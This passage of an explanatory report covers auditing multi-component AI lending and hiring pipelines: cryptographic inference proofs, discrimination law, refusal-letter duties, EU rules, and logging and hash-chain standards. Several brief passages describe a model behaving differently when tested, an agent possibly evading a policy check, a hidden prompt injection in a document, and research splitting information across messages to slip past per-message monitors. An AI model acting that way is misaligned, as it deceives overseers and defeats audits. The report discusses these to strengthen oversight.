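*W*(*a*, *b*) = 2 + *a* − *b* − *ab*

*X*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* − 2*b* + 4*ab*

The letters *a* and *b* now stand for positions, not test results. The verifier knows the inputs, and therefore *X*, but not the weights.

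| Step | What the provider sends | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f*(*a*) = 7 + 4*a* − *a*² | Checks that *f*(0) + *f*(1) = 17, picks *a* = 5 at random and calculates *f*(5) = 2 |
| 2 | *g*(*b*) = −14 + 138*b* − 108*b*² | Checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2, picks *b* = 3 at random and calculates *g*(3) = −572 |
| 3 | *W*(5, 3) = −11, with proof that it matches the commitment | Calculates *X*(5, 3) = 52 and checks that −11 × 52 = −572 |

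The provider gets *f* by adding *W* × *X* for *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, and gets *g* by setting *a* to 5 in *W* × *X*. If it falsely claimed a total of 18, it would have to send a false *f*. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a number chosen at random from a vast range would almost certainly expose the false claim by the last step. Real systems use remainders here too, and a zero-knowledge version masks *f* and *g* so they don't reveal the weights. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, and a sum of a billion terms needs about 30.

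### What proofs cost in late 2026

These proofs now work for large models, but they take substantial computation. The table compares zkLLM, an older system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured, with Anthropic's FlashProve and the system Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*. The hardware and requests differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

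| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion; 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion; 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 seconds |

FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which limits the computation needed. Pogorelec reports that proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes but is done only once per model. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model, and a 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents.

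A vendor with a secret model may find neither system ideal. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Sable proves the whole reply, including random choices and where the reply ends, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so repeated proofs would eventually leak secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

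The proved model must also use exact whole-number arithmetic, which can change its answers. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. A lender would therefore need to test and use the whole-number version, as well as prove things about it.

Methods that need less computation offer different assurances. Xia and colleagues note that trusted hardware is fast but requires trusting its manufacturer. The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals values along a path through the model instead of proving the whole calculation, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) uses secure computation to verify a 7-billion-parameter model about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge method,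 but the two methods' guarantees are not identical.

For Ruiz's lender, the main benefit would be that an outside test stays relevant after it is done. The auditor could test the vendor's scorer under one commitment, and the lender could then require proof that every later score came from the same model. A silent update would fail this check, but a model that detected tests and behaved differently during them would still pass.

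A pipeline could also link its components' proofs. *NanoZK* (2026) does this within a model by committing to the values that pass between layers and proving each layer separately. In the lender's pipeline, the income estimator's proof could end with a commitment to $2,100, and the scorer's could begin with the same commitment. Both proofs would be valid for Ruiz's application, because each component calculated correctly from the numbers it received.

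## What does the law require when a decision passes through several stages?

Discrimination law had to deal with multi-stage decisions long before employers and lenders used AI. US law gives job applicants a clear claim when one stage of a hiring process is unfair, even if the overall result is fair. Their claim is much less certain when the overall result is unfair but each stage looks acceptable. Other laws require lenders to explain refusals or companies to keep records, but they usually place each duty on one company, which may control only part of the pipeline.

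### A fair result after an unfair test

In December 1978, a Connecticut state agency gave a written test to employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors. Those who failed went no further. Among those who passed, the state considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also applied what an appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed. Leagle's copy of the later court opinion lists the pass counts, and FindLaw's copy gives the promotions:

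| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion, out of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The second stage more than offset the effect of the first, but four Black employees who had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years failed the test and lost their chance of a permanent post. They brought a disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes one group can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the practice is related to the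 job.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), counsel told the Supreme Court that the Black pass rate on a promotion test was 68% of the white rate. Connecticut did not dispute that the test had a disparate impact, but argued that the final promotion results excused it. The Court rejected this defence 5–4. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete. Promoting other Black candidates did nothing for the people the test had shut out. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills the job required.

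Justice Lewis Powell dissented, writing that the majority had confused the law's aim with its method of proof. Title VII is meant to protect individuals, he argued, but a disparate-impact plaintiff proves discrimination with group figures, so an employer should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. Powell also predicted that employers would drop their tests, pay for expensive studies to justify them or adopt "simple quota hiring".

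Powell's point about proof is strong if the group's overall result is what matters. It is weaker for a pass-fail stage, because a person who fails there gets no benefit from a later stage that favours the group. Powell suggested that the ruling might not cover a process that combines several measures without making any of them a pass-fail barrier. A résumé screen that rejects applicants outright is like Connecticut's test, but the ruling may not cover a résumé score that a later agent weighs against other evidence.

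### The guidelines look at the whole first

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

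A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. In Connecticut's final promotions, for example, white candidates were promoted at only 0.59 times the rate of Black candidates, but with 46 promotions in all, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

The guidelines also set out a "bottom line" approach, in which an employer first calculates the selection rates for the whole process. If these show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine the components, or take action against it over one of them. If they do show one, the employer should evaluate each component. This policy covers only which cases the agencies pursue, so a rejected applicant can still sue over one stage, as *Teal* confirmed.

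Checking the whole process first would expose the gap left by the résumé screen and skills test that each passed 60% of both groups. Checking the components next is less reliable. At the company whose screen and interview each had a ratio of 0.85, the whole process fails the four-fifths rule, but both components pass.

If an employer has not kept data on adverse impact and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the guidelines let the agencies infer that the selection process is the cause. An American employer would run this risk if it relied on a platform like Barcelona's, which kept no record of the people it excluded.

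### When the stages cannot be separated

A Title VII plaintiff normally has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Congress added an exception in 1991, now in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*. A court may treat a decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff can demonstrate that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

This matters because a disparity can be easier to prove for a whole process than for any of its stages. Suppose 400 people from each of two groups apply for a job:

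| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the screen | 160 of 400 | 136 of 400 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Pass the interview | 80 of 160 | 58 of 136 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Get the job, out of all applicants | 80 of 400 | 58 of 400 | 0.73 | 4% |

At the usual 5% threshold, the disparity is significant for the whole process but not for either stage. An employer with separate results for the two stages could argue that the exception does not apply and that the plaintiff has not proved a case against either stage. If nobody kept separate results, the plaintiff has a better argument for relying on the last row. Keeping separate records could therefore weaken a plaintiff's claim even when both stages contributed to the harm.

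In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn discuss how causation becomes more complicated to prove when an employer screens applicants with two or more practices. The résumé screen and skills test are an extreme case. Removing either one would eliminate the gap, and the skills test looks unfair only when measured on applicants who passed the screen. A court that insisted on blaming a single practice would have to choose which group of applicants to measure.

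Whether an AI pipeline qualifies for the exception probably depends on why an auditor can't separate its parts. A vendor's secrecy is a weak reason, since a court can order the vendor to disclose its results. Incompatible internal representations are also a weak reason, because a court needs to know whom each stage rejected, which it can learn without reading activations. Lost intermediate results are a better reason, although an expert might be able to recreate them by running the old applications through the pipeline again.

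The exception fits best when the components have no separate decisions to measure. In Gao and Jiang's two-agent screening procedure, the decision came from the agents' exchange, so neither agent had a pass rate of its own. A memorandum that Congress designated as the legislative history of this part of the 1991 Act supports a fairly broad reading of the exception. Under its example, a court could treat height and weight requirements as one practice because they work together to measure strength, even though an employer can easily calculate the effect of each.

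### Federal enforcement in 2026

Federal agencies have largely turned away from disparate-impact cases. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give these cases lower priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that the guidelines pressure employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. It would limit disparate-impact claims to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A plaintiff would have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. An employer would need only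 a rational business purpose for the practice.

Causation would be especially hard to prove in a pipeline. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the guidelines' expectation that employers find the component responsible for a disparity, because in its view the challenger bears that burden. But the employer has the logs and vendor contracts, while a rejected applicant may not know how many components there were. The opinion does not discuss the exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated.

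Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents on 30 June. Former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring.

Employers still have reason to test for disparities. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. The opinion also does not address age discrimination claims.

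The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made a similar change for credit in April 2026, when it amended Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal.

### Vendors in court

Two private lawsuits concern companies that supply hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied to more than 100 jobs at companies that used them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a collective age-discrimination claim.

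More than 15,000 people have joined the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break it up and to refuse to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions.

Workday also argues there is no single system to judge. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

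If Lin accepts this argument, applicants may have to bring separate cases, and each would need to find out which features a particular employer had switched on. Members of the age collective already have to show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. The information that would show whether it did is in Workday's logs and its customers' settings.

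The exception for inseparable elements does not directly help the age claims, because Congress added it to Title VII, not to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in age cases must still identify the specific practice responsible.

Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, 2026, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*). The hearing on the age collective is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

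*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an AI score for a job applicant triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The Act lets people see and dispute the files that reporting agencies keep on them. It also requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see an intermediate result of a hiring pipeline without first proving discrimination.

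### One tool at a time in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human judgement.

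The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose a recruiter gives equal weight to a résumé score and a skills score from separate vendors. The employer could argue that neither tool needs an audit because neither score outweighs the other, even if the two scores together determine who gets an interview.

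Even when the law applies, it requires only a component audit. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The rules sometimes let an employer rely on data pooled from other employers, whose applicants may have passed through different earlier stages. The audit does not have to cover age, so a compliant audit could miss the disparity that the Workday collective alleges.

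Compliance has also been hard to measure. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law or may not use a tool that it covers, and outsiders cannot tell which. Mills puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the city must find a violation before it can impose a fine. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

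Colorado's 2024 AI law took a broader approach. It would have required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies more on notices, documentation and explanations after an unfavourable decision.

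### What Ruiz's refusal letter has to explain

Lenders have a stronger duty to explain their decisions than employers do. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough.

The regulation's official commentary covers decisions with several stages. If a lender combines a scoring system with individual judgement, the reasons it gives must come from the part that the applicant failed. Ana Ruiz failed on the score, because the deciding agent only compared the vendor's 17% with the lender's 15% ceiling. Her letter must therefore give the main factors behind the vendor's score.

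"Insufficient income" may not be an adequate answer. In the earlier comparison with a baseline applicant, Ruiz's credit file added five points to her estimated risk and her income added three. The commentary does not require that method, but it does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason. The letter should probably also mention specific problems in the credit file, such as recent missed payments. The lender cannot be that specific unless the vendor reports which entries in the file raised the score.

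The vendor's secrecy doesn't excuse the lender. The CFPB took this position about complex algorithms in a 2022 circular, and the regulation has no exception for models a lender cannot explain. A lender that buys a score therefore needs a contract that entitles it to accurate reasons for each applicant.

But even a letter that met every requirement could leave out what went wrong. Under the commentary, the letter should give the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The document reader dropped the explanation of Ruiz's unpaid leave, so no later component considered the leave and the lender would not have to mention it. Because the scorer used her credit-bureau file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would let Ruiz obtain a copy and dispute any errors. That would help her correct a false default in the file but not the lender's reading of her payslips, although a clear letter might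 prompt her to complain.

Banking supervisors treat the same pipeline as a source of risk to the bank. In letter SR 11-7, their main US guidance on models from 2011, the Federal Reserve told banks to validate their own use of vendors' models, even when they couldn't see inside them, and to consider how models interact. In April 2026, federal bank regulators replaced the letter with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI.

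If Ruiz's lender were a bank, the new guidance would cover the income estimator and the credit-risk scorer but probably not the document reader or the deciding agent. The bank would still have a general duty to manage its risks, but the model-specific guidance probably would not apply to the component that lost the explanation.

### Logs, suppliers and explanations in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

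High-risk systems will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers, which develop a system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This would preserve much of the evidence an investigator needs, but the logs would be split between companies, with Ruiz's lender and the vendor each keeping their own. The Act does not specify a common identifier that would let an auditor match the two sets of records for one application.

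The Act's rules on suppliers could fill part of this gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A lender that assembled its own pipeline would probably count as the provider of the whole system, so it could use this rule to demand factor-level reasons and test results from the scorer's vendor. The rule protects trade secrets and exempts many free and open-source components, though not general-purpose AI models. A small lender may also have little bargaining power over the agreement's terms.

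People will also gain a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The deployer will have to explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. This could reveal more than a US refusal letter. Ruiz might learn from an account of the procedure that the system took only three amounts from her documents, and she could then point to the letter it had left out. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so it should have little practical effect before December 2027.

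EU data-protection law already applies directly to some vendors. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency supplied a loan applicant's score to a bank, which refused the loan. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the bank had made a decision. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank usually lacks the information needed to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to provide it.

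In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Ruiz could use these rulings to question the vendor about its 17%, but the vendor could explain only what it did with the $2,100 it received.

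### Who is responsible for the whole?

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh write that each organisation involved in an algorithmic system has an "accountability horizon", beyond which it cannot see who else is involved or what they do. Ruiz's lender knows its vendor, but may not know whose data trained the scorer or which cloud company runs it.

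Dividing the work can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought ethical problems were for someone earlier or later in the chain to handle, partly because software engineering encourages developers to treat each module as separate.

One legal response is to hold the deployer responsible whatever happened upstream. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Regulation B similarly holds lenders responsible for scores they buy. The applicant then has one company to pursue, and that company has a reason to demand information from its vendors. This approach works less well when deployers have little choice of vendor or cannot tell a good component from a bad one.

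The plaintiffs in *Mobley* want vendors to be liable as well, which would put pressure on the companies that can change the components. Workday's reply is partly persuasive, because a vendor may not know how a customer configured its tool or what the other stages did. In the résumé-screen and skills-test example, only the employer chose to combine the tests, so it makes sense to hold only the employer responsible. If the employer had asked for matched results and a vendor had refused, the vendor would share the blame.

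The EU's new product-liability rules apply to products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. They can make the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. But they don't solve the problem for applicants, because they compensate for injury, property damage and loss of data, not for discrimination or a refused loan on its own.

Much therefore depends on contracts. Ruiz's lender could require its vendor to give reasons for each score, announce model updates and accept joint tests. It could also make the vendor pay part of any legal claim, but that would only move the cost. To find out why Ruiz lost her loan, the lender would still need the vendor to keep records of her application that matched the lender's own.

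## What records would components have to share for the whole to be audited?

For the vendor's records to match the lender's, the two companies would have to agree on what each component writes down at every handoff. The auditor's questions determine most of the list. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues reduce them to five:

| Auditor's question | What the handoff record needs |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The output, the time and any failed attempts |
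| In what context? | A case identifier that every component uses, the full input and the sources relied on |
| Did it comply with policy? | The authority for the action, including the policy then in force |
| Who was responsible? | The sender, the recipient and the version of each |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Proof that nobody has altered the record |

The record should include failed attempts because they can change how an auditor interprets a successful one. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that sends an email after a policy check blocks the first version and a person approves the second. If the log contains only the email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or evaded the policy. A gap in a log is also ambiguous because the step may not have happened or the software may not have recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each step could distinguish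 these two cases.

The records need separate entries for the input an agent received and the sources it relied on, because an agent can read a document without using it. In a scenario from *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a malicious instruction hidden in a document passes through several steps before it triggers a harmful action. An investigator then has to work out which content influenced which step.

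### One handoff in Ana Ruiz's application

Here is the record that the document reader's handoff to the income estimator might produce:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Case | Loan application 1047 |
| Sender and recipient | Document reader, income estimator |
| Version | Reader 3.2, covering its model, instructions and output form |
| Full input | The assignment, three payslips and the employer's letter |
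| Output | $2,600, $2,600, $1,100 |
| Sources relied on | Three payslips |
| Authority | Lending policy 12, which allows the reader to extract income figures |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Proof | Fingerprints of this record and the previous one, with a signature |

The fault is visible as soon as the auditor compares the input with the sources. The letter went in, and nothing in the output came from it. If the other components keep the same kind of record, the auditor can answer several questions that were out of reach before:

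| Question | Can the joined records answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the letter arrive? | Yes, it is in the reader's input |
| Where did its content drop out? | Yes, between the reader's input and output |
| Did the reader break a rule? | Yes. It didn't, because version 3.2 of the form has no field for explanations |
| Did the lender keep its promise not to count documented care leave? | Yes. It didn't, because the payslip from the month of leave lowered her income figure |
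| Who chose the form? | Only if the version entry leads to a named person |
| Why does $2,100 produce a 17% risk? | No, the vendor would have to give reasons or allow tests |
| Would Ruiz have repaid? | No |
| Does the pipeline disadvantage her group? | Not from one case, but possibly from many cases with group data |

Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identifier to a named owner who oversees its configuration. The auditor could then ask that owner about the form.

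"Sources relied on" is the least dependable entry. Software can record which files it placed in the reader agent's context, but not which ones affected the answer. The lender could get better evidence by requiring the agent to cite a file and page number for every amount. The agent would still be generating those citations itself, so an auditor should check a sample against the files.

### Joining the records

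Joining records can reveal things that no single record contains. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected information across several messages so that each message passed a check on its own. Of the same 480 prohibited actions, checking the messages one at a time let through 413, while checking them together let through none. The researchers built the cases to defeat the one-at-a-time check, so the figures show that this failure can happen but don't estimate how common it is.

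In another of their experiments, the researchers spread the information across as many agents as possible. All the pieces were present, but the links between them were not always usable, and the system could not connect the pieces in 19 of 168 runs.

A digital signature shows who produced a record and whether anyone has changed it since. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) points out that signatures alone don't connect one agent's record to the next. Suppose the lender ran Ruiz's application twice because her first upload was incomplete. Every record from both runs would have a genuine signature and the right case number, but an auditor couldn't be sure which set of payslip amounts led to the 17%.

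The usual solution is a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any record into a short fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find two records with the same one. If *r*ₖ is the *k*th record, its fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₖ = *H*(*r*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁)

The scorer's record would then contain the fingerprint of the income estimate it received, and that estimate would contain the fingerprint of the reader's amounts. Changing an amount would change every later fingerprint. When several sub-agents report to one orchestrator, the orchestrator's record can include all of their fingerprints.

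A company that holds the whole chain and its own signing keys could still rewrite everything and sign it again. To prevent this, it can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain for this and requires that a neutral party be able to check the record in a dispute without trusting either company. A regulator or an independent registry could hold the fingerprints just as well if both companies trusted it.

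### An unaltered record can still be incomplete

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, warn against treating protection from tampering as evidence of completeness. They cite a company that fingerprinted the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so the fingerprints were correct only for the part it had read.

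Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include its scope: whether the reading finished, what material the record draws on, and what it leaves out and why. For Ruiz, the reader's statement might be "four files received, four read; explanatory text omitted because the form has no field for it". The lender should add this statement to the minimum record. An auditor could then find the problem without comparing inputs and outputs, and the deciding agent could ask for the letter before refusing the loan.

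### What existing standards record

No widely used standard covers the whole list, but several cover parts of it. The simplest is *Trace Context*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). When one web service calls another, it sends a header containing an identifier for the whole request and another for the current step. W3C approved the standard in February 2020 and reissued it with editorial changes in November 2021, according to its *Trace Context publication history*. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still listed a second version as work to be done.

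The request identifier can't replace Ruiz's case number. A loan application may involve many requests over several days, each with its own identifier. The standard also lets a service at the edge of a company's network discard an incoming identifier and create a new one, which would break the link between the lender's records and the vendor's.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines common names for the details of each step. Its conventions for generative AI cover the type of operation, the model's provider, the model requested, the model that answered and the number of tokens. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says that prompts and responses are not recorded by default because they often contain personal data. With those settings, the lender would know that the reader's model had processed several thousand tokens, but not that some of them came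 from a letter about unpaid leave. In TraceElephant's tests, failures were harder to trace without the agents' inputs.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenObserve calls the ones for chat mature, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists them as "Development", as does its companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August.

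W3C's 2013 PROV standard is better at describing where information came from. It connects things such as documents to the activities that used or produced them, and to the people, organisations or software responsible. In PROV's terms, the reader's activity *used* the letter, but none of the three amounts *was derived from* it. Another relation, *acted on behalf of*, links an agent to whoever delegated the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that following these links reproduces the whole chain of delegation. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds categories for prompts, responses and tool use. PROV supplies a vocabulary, but each organisation decides what to record.

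The two best-known agent protocols deal with communication more than record-keeping. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. Its messages contain the tool's name, the details of the request and the result. The specification recommends that the software making the request keep a log of tool use for audits, but it doesn't define a shared audit record.

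Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together without sharing memory, tools or context. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and receive messages and finished work in return. A vendor can offer an agent without revealing how it works, and the customer doesn't need to understand the vendor's system. But an auditor who has every A2A message still has only what the agents sent each other. If Ruiz's document reader were an A2A agent, it could return only three amounts and still complete its task perfectly.

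*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes an audit record for A2A with 12 fields, including the workflow, the calling agent, the permissions it used and the outcome. The guide says every log should include a task description, but its example identifies the task only by a number and the name of a skill. An auditor would know that the lender's agent had asked for document extraction but not what it had asked the reader to extract.

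ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, is closer to an official answer. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the standard had reached its final draft, while a European companion was still out for comment. Both are meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the standard covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. This published scope doesn't mention an identifier shared between companies.

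The most useful standard for recording authority is RFC 8693 from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds on. It lets a service exchange one access token for another. The new token can name both the person whose authority it carries and the software acting for them. It can also list earlier software in the chain, but under the standard, those names are only informational and access decisions are based on the current actor. Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, would let agents sign their requests to websites. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an initiative on agent standards, with agent identity among its first subjects.

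| Standard | Status | What it records | Message content by default? | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | In force since 2020 | Identifiers for a request and its steps | No | Inputs, outputs, authority |
| OpenTelemetry for generative AI | In development, with no release by 21 August 2026 | Operation, model, token counts, timing | No | Authority, proof against tampering |
| PROV | In force since 2013 | Origins of information, delegation | Optional | Required fields, proof against tampering |
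| MCP | In use, under the Linux Foundation | Tool requests and results | Yes in the messages, but storage is optional | The reason for a request, a case identifier |
| A2A | In use, under the Linux Foundation | Tasks, messages and finished work | Yes in the messages, but storage is optional | The agent's sources and internal steps |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | Events in an AI system | Not part of the published scope | A shared identifier is not in the published scope |
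| RFC 8693 | In force since 2020 | Whose authority an agent is using | No | The task and its result |

A lender could combine these by putting its case number alongside the Trace Context identifiers, using PROV to describe the sources and RFC 8693 tokens to record authority, and storing the inputs in its own hash chain. It would have to write its own rules for the scope statement and the version of the form. The vendor would have to adopt the same combination, but the standards don't require it to.

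### Who can insist on the records

Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, divide agent systems into three tiers according to the rules that bind the agents' owners.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent. It can require full logs and give each running copy of an agent its own identifier, so that investigators can distinguish two copies of the same document reader. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing the records directly by having reviewers try to reconstruct what happened in a sample of finished runs. The organisation measures how often they are right, how long they take and which handoffs they miss. Ruiz's lender could do this now for the three components it runs. By Reid and colleagues' definition, renting the reader's language model from a provider doesn't change the tier, because the lender and the provider jointly run one agent.

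Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules through a joint agreement or the terms of a platform. The lender and its scoring vendor could use such an agreement, even though the scorer is a statistical model and not an agent. The agreement can require each company to keep and sign its own part of the log, with common identifiers to join the parts. A signature commits a company to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true, so both sides should record each handoff. If the lender's log shows $2,100 going out and the vendor's shows $1,200 coming in, the auditor knows to examine that handoff.

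Records need especially precise timing to settle disputes about authority. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then reduces the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. A record that said only "authorised" would support both companies' versions of events. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) includes withdrawn permissions in its list of evidence for work that crosses organisations. The approach in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* goes further, storing a fingerprint of the permissions in force at the moment of each decision.

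In open environments, agents meet on the public internet and no one can impose a shared record on everyone. Reid and colleagues identify the lack of a trusted issuer of agent identities as a basic obstacle. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but an agent that someone runs on their own computer has no such issuer. They compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. No such service exists for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to start one.

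A lender can end up in this tier unintentionally. If Ruiz asked a personal AI agent to upload her payslips and it left out the letter, the lender's log would correctly show that no letter arrived. The missing step would be on her agent's side, and the lender has no right to that agent's records. Before deciding, the lender could at least send her a list of the files it received.

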